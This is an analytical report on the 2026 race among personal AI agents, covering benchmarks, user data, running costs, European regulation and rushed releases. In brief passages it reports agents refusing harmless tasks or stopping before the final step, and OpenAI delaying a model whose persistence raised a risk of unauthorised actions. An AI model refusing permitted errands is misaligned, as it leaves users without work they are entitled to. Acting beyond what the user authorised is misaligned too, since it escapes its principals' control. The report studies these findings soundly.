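By autumn 2026, Google had one of the best models, hundreds of millions of Gemini users, and many of those users' email, but Meta's Muse drew far more attention. A company might gain an advantage in personal agents from better models, existing data and users, lower running costs, or permission from governments and websites to operate. All four matter, but a large audience and the money to serve it explain the events of 2026 better than model quality does.

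### Model quality

The leading companies' models are now close together. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) gives Neon 61 points on an index that combines many tests, third behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Google caught up only recently. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon, released in late September, was Google's first proprietary model above the Flash class in over seven months and scored 23 points more than the previous one. Spark therefore almost certainly ran on small, fast models during its first summer, while rivals had larger ones.

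*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) is a hard test of computer use with 108 tasks, which take a person a median of about 1.6 hours each. In one task, the agent files an expense claim. It has to get the amount from messy receipts, trace the order through email and a bank account, respond to a new email that changes the task, and ask the user about an inconsistency. Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average, and an agent gets partial credit for those it reaches. The scores in the table come from Steel, which tracks benchmark results, and Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026).

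| Model | Partial score | Tasks fully completed | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic modified tasks and grading |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 72.6% | Not given | Offline tasks only |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 69.2% | Not given | Offline tasks only, best of three runs |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 66.9% | 32.0% | Meta's own harness |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 59.0% | Not given | Several actions per step |

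The companies ran these tests under different conditions, so a gap of a few points means little. The difference between the two columns of scores matters more, because an agent that reaches 25 of 27 checkpoints may still have left the expense claim unsubmitted. XLANG Lab found that the models it tested forgot constraints, missed information that arrived partway through, guessed when they should have asked the user, and didn't check their work. They seldom failed at clicking or typing.

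Other tests put other companies in front. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on tasks from eleven professional fields. *Google's Gemini 4 Neon Takes the LiveBench Crown From OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Neon leads a browser-use test with 95.6%, against 93.3% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Artificial Analysis found that Neon produced the best-presented work on long office tasks. On a Google-designed test of office work with complex visual files, Neon scored 56%, one point behind Fable 5.2. A good test score also doesn't mean that a model can meet an employer's standards. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees.

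All of this is only loosely related to personal errands. The GDPx fields include chip design and quantitative trading, while an errand may depend on whether a dentist replies, whether a shop's website blocks the agent, and what the user forgot to mention. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought Fable 5.2 would be no better than the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 for most household uses.

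A few researchers have tested agents on errands directly, mostly with models that are now out of date. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 153 everyday tasks on 144 live websites, such as booking appointments and applying for jobs, and blocked the final submission so that no real order went through. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 33.3% of the tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro 9.8% and GPT-5.4 6.5%. The small Gemini 3 Flash did about twice as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a model's general strength was a poor guide to its score. Some agents refused harmless tasks or stopped just before the final step.

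*Claw-Anything* (2026) simulates months of a person's digital life, with about ten services involved in each task. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 34.5% of first attempts and Claude Opus 4.7 on 31.8%. Opus 4.7 succeeded on all three attempts for only 13.5% of tasks, which would be frustrating in an agent that manages someone's calendar. Extra training raised a small open model from 9.8% to 33.5%, almost level with GPT-5.5. The same program generated the training and test tasks, so part of that gain may not carry over to real life. Still, the result suggests that a company doesn't need the largest model to compete.

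The harness matters about as much as the model. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (Olieslagers, Pujol et al., 2026) tested agents in a simulated world of businesses and people who answer emails and phone calls. With basic instructions, Opus 5.5 completed 64% of errands and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 51%. Fo, an agent made by the researchers' own company, Wajo, completed 71%. OpenClaw completed 42%, though it had fewer tools. Much of Fo's advantage came from following through on tasks. For example, when the user put off a decision until after the weekend, Fo set a reminder, while a model without the harness only replied.

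The researchers couldn't test the commercial agents most similar to Fo because those agents have no public API, so there is no like-for-like measurement of whether Muse, Dots or Spark is best at errands. Muse is the strongest counterexample to the idea that a better model gives a company the advantage. It became the most talked-about agent of the year on a model that few people considered the best.

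### Data and users

The Chinese commentary *请来Claude老祖，谷歌能借Agent翻身吗？* (DoNews, 2026) argues that Google may be better suited to building agents than almost any other company. In its example, a user asks Google's work agent to arrange a meeting with the people who ran the last event, without naming them. The agent can identify them from old emails, group chats and calendar entries, then check when they are free.

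But other companies' agents can also use this data, because users can connect Gmail to them. Many users work in Gmail, so rival office agents already rely on Google's products. Google's advantage is a shorter setup and closer integration. Access is also worth little if the agent doesn't use it well. When an errand depended on the user's contacts, Olieslagers and colleagues found that a model with basic instructions searched the address book first. Fo often checked only its own memory, found nothing and asked the user.

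DoNews compares Spark's launch to a dud shell and blames the difficulty of changing a large company. A start-up can design an agent from scratch and connect it to other people's services, while Google has to reorganise products it built over more than 20 years, avoid upsetting their users and decide who is responsible when something breaks. DoNews sees the same pattern in chatbots. Google engineers had one working internally by 2020, but managers wouldn't release it, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT first.

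That history fits chatbots better than agents. Google released Spark more than three months before Meta released Muse, so Google wasn't late. Spark's price and Meta's advertising are simpler explanations.

Muse is also a weak counterexample to the idea that existing users matter, because Meta has billions of them. Meta had less of people's email and calendar data than Google did, but it could put an agent in WhatsApp and advertise it on Facebook and Instagram. Muse's success suggests that reaching people matters more than already holding their documents. OpenClaw is a better counterexample, as it became famous within weeks with no existing users or data. Its audience was mostly programmers, though, and nobody has shown that an unknown company can reach ordinary households the same way.

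### The cost of running an agent all day

An always-on agent costs money even when nothing happens. The published prices of several models allow a rough estimate for one household, under these assumptions:

- The agent checks an inbox every 30 minutes, day and night. Each of the 48 daily checks is one call to the model, with 5,000 tokens of input and 200 of output. None of the input comes from the cache.
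- The agent also runs three errands a day, each of 20 calls. The first prompt has 5,000 tokens and each later one has 1,000 more, which makes 290,000 input tokens per errand. Of these, 24,000 are new and 266,000 come from the cache at a reduced price.
- Each call in an errand produces 300 tokens of output, including any reasoning the user doesn't see.
- A month has 30 days. The estimate leaves out charges for writing to or storing the cache, the virtual machine, the browser and any outside service.

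Google Cloud lists the prices of Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Neon. Morph's *Gemini API Pricing (November 2026)* (2026) gives the price of Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (2026) gives the price of Claude Opus 5.5.

| Model | Price per million tokens: new input, cached input, output | Inbox checks, per month | Errands, per month | Total |
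|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.75, $0.075, $3.75 | $6.48 | $5.44 | $11.92 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | $1.50, $0.075, $7.50 | $12.96 | $9.09 | $22.05 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $3, $0.15, $15 | $25.92 | $18.17 | $44.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4, $0.20, $20 | $34.56 | $24.23 | $58.79 |

Google's free agent runs on Hydrogen, so this household would use $22 of computing a month at list prices and pay nothing. Google's own cost is presumably lower, because list prices normally include a profit. OpenAI had a harder problem when it launched Dots on GPT-6 Astra, which cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to MindStudio. At those prices, the inbox checks alone would cost $86 a month, which helps explain why Dots started with subscribers who paid at least $100.

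In this example, checking for work costs more than doing it. Checking every five minutes with Hydrogen would raise the cost of the checks from $13 to $78. A company can avoid most of this cost by waking the agent only when an email arrives, or by having a cheaper model do the checking. Caching also cuts the cost of the errands from $43 to $9.

Real errands can use far more tokens. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the average errand on a live website used 5.47 million tokens with Claude Sonnet 4.6, about 19 times the figure assumed here, and cost $7.51. Three a day would cost $676 a month. GLM-5, an open Chinese model, cost $0.64 per errand and completed 24.2% of them. Dividing cost by success rate gives about $2.60 per completed errand for GLM-5 and $22.50 for Sonnet, though GLM-5 failed about three errands in four.

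Old conversations can also use more tokens than scheduled checks. *I reduced my OpenClaw token usage by 10x* describes cutting daily use from about 2.2 million tokens to 256,000, mainly by condensing long conversations, resetting old ones and removing duplicated work. Reducing the scheduled check, called the heartbeat, to once a day made only a small difference.

A company that makes its own model has an advantage. *Who is OpenClaw for?* points out that AI companies often subsidise monthly subscriptions, while an OpenClaw owner who can't use a Claude subscription has to pay for every token. The same model can therefore be much cheaper inside Anthropic's own product.

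The best evidence for the cost explanation is that OpenAI brought Dots to its $20 plan only after finding cheaper ways to run them. But OpenClaw spread while its users paid their own model bills, and Meta gave Muse away before anyone knew whether it could make money. Cost seems to limit how many people a company can serve, and for how long, more than it determines which agent people want, though a rich company can ignore that limit for a while.

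### Permission from governments and websites

In August 2026, Spark was unavailable in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland on any paid plan. Belfiore (2026), in *Gemini Spark*, reports that Google gave no reason in its documentation. In November, Google made the agent free in six countries, none of them in Europe.

Belfiore compares the situation to Apple's. In June, Apple indefinitely postponed Siri AI in the European Union because of a dispute over the Digital Markets Act, a law that puts special duties on the largest technology platforms. The European Commission holds that rival assistants should have access to a device's features comparable to Siri's. Apple had offered an interim arrangement called Trusted System Agent.

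Google faces a similar dispute. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must give rival AI services access to the Android features that Gemini uses. If Google had to give competitors the same access as its own agent, it might prefer to hold the agent back. But that is a guess, and two facts count against it. The Digital Markets Act doesn't apply in the United Kingdom or Switzerland, where Spark was also unavailable. Spark also runs mostly in Google's cloud, so it depends less on special access to the phone than Siri does. Privacy law is another possible reason, since all these countries have similar rules on personal data. Google may also treat Europe as one region when it plans releases.

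OpenAI brought Dots to all three places on December 2, nine weeks after the American launch, so European rules evidently don't forbid an always-on agent. They may still restrict Google more, because it controls the phone's operating system as well as the agent. If Google stays out of these markets for long, OpenAI will have time to win over European users who would otherwise have started with the agent in their Gmail account.

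Websites can also refuse permission. Zhang and colleagues found that bot-detection systems frequently stopped agents on live sites. Amazon deliberately blocked Muse, but this gave Google and OpenAI little advantage because Amazon was trying to keep their agents out too. Muse is again the strongest counterexample. It reached the top of the American App Store even though it was available in only one country and couldn't shop at Amazon.

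### Rivals that supply one another

Google's workplace agent can hand a task to Anthropic's Claude, even though the two companies compete for the same office customers. According to DoNews, Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, described the agent and the model behind it as separate choices. One reason Google gives is that the best model can change every few months. Google plans to add other companies' models later.

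Google's own test results suggest a less flattering reason for offering Claude: it was better at some of the work customers would give the agent, and offering it was quicker than waiting for Gemini to catch up. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work done through typed commands, Google reported 57.4% for Argon and 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. On a software engineering test, it reported 55.0% for Argon and 62.3% for Claude.

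Elon Musk had announced a day earlier that Grok Bot would also choose a model for each task, with Claude as one of the options. DoNews offers some reasons why both companies turned to Anthropic instead of OpenAI. Google already sold Claude to its cloud customers and supplied Anthropic with computing power, while Musk was in court against OpenAI. OpenAI was also selling Dots, which competed more directly with both agents than any Anthropic product did.

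These deals further weaken the case that model quality is what gives a company an advantage. Owning the best model is less of an advantage if other companies can rent it, though they then pay a competitor for each use and depend on that competitor's prices.

Google has also given outside agents access to Android. *Ce projet de Google transforme votre smartphone Android en terrain de jeu* (Legouge, 2026) reports that Google's ARTEMIS project lets Claude, OpenAI's Codex or OpenClaw carry out a series of actions on a real Android phone through MCP. This could help agents use services that work best, or only, as phone apps.

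Google keeps its advantage on phones even with ARTEMIS, which requires someone to connect an agent to the phone through MCP and so will appeal mostly to developers and enthusiasts. The European proceedings concern how well rival assistants can work on ordinary people's phones, which affects a much larger audience. Google can gain from ARTEMIS because it makes Android more useful to people who build agents, whereas letting rival assistants work well on ordinary phones could draw users away from Gemini.

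### Whether competition hurried releases

The clearest evidence of haste comes from a source inside Meta, who told Koebler that the company had rushed out weak protections just before Muse's launch. Meta also tried using human contractors to handle some of Muse's calls. TechSpot reports that one contractor made a racist remark during a call, and that Meta ended the experiment after employees objected on privacy grounds. The episode is evidence that Meta was careless, but also that an internal check worked.

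Rivalry may not have caused the rush, since companies also rush to meet their own deadlines. Muse launched three weeks before Dots, when no other large company was offering Americans a free agent of this kind. But Meta could see that its competitors were working on agents, and being first with a free one was very valuable.

Artificial Analysis counted four new Google models in the seven weeks to November 18. That pace leaves Google little time to learn from how people use one model before the next replaces it, although Google may have been testing all four in parallel for months.

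OpenAI provides the best evidence on the other side. The day before it announced Dots, it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, when a new model would have been most useful for publicity. According to TechSpot, OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that the company had to weigh this against unauthorised actions. Persistence is one of the main things customers want from an always-on agent, so OpenAI held back something valuable. The delay was easier to accept because Dots could launch on GPT-6 Astra instead, and within two months OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra.

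Companies also released many products in stages:

- OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations first and planned to reach all paying ChatGPT users over the following days.
- Google gave Argon to selected users first, and in mid-October its agent for work was still in a private preview, according to DoNews.
- Spark took almost six months to get from trusted testers to free users, and Google added phone calls and payments last.

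A gradual release lets a company find problems while they affect fewer people. It is weaker evidence of caution than it looks, because a company short of computing power would also release gradually. Altman cited both caution and limited computing power as reasons for starting Dots with the most expensive plans. A stage that lasts only a few days can catch crashes and obvious misbehaviour, but probably not a false memory that causes harm a month later.

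Safety work doesn't have to make an agent less useful. When Olieslagers and colleagues switched on Fo's guardrails, the share of risky situations in which it did only what the user had agreed to rose from 88% to 94%, and it completed about as many errands as before. The guardrails had small drawbacks. Fo asked slightly more questions and sometimes removed a detail that the user had wanted to share in a message. If other agents work similarly, a company that skips such guardrails launches earlier but doesn't get a more capable product.

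There is therefore good evidence that Muse was rushed, but it is uncertain whether Spark and Dots were. Outsiders can't run the same tests on all three, so most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, employees who talk to reporters, and flaws that researchers find after launch.
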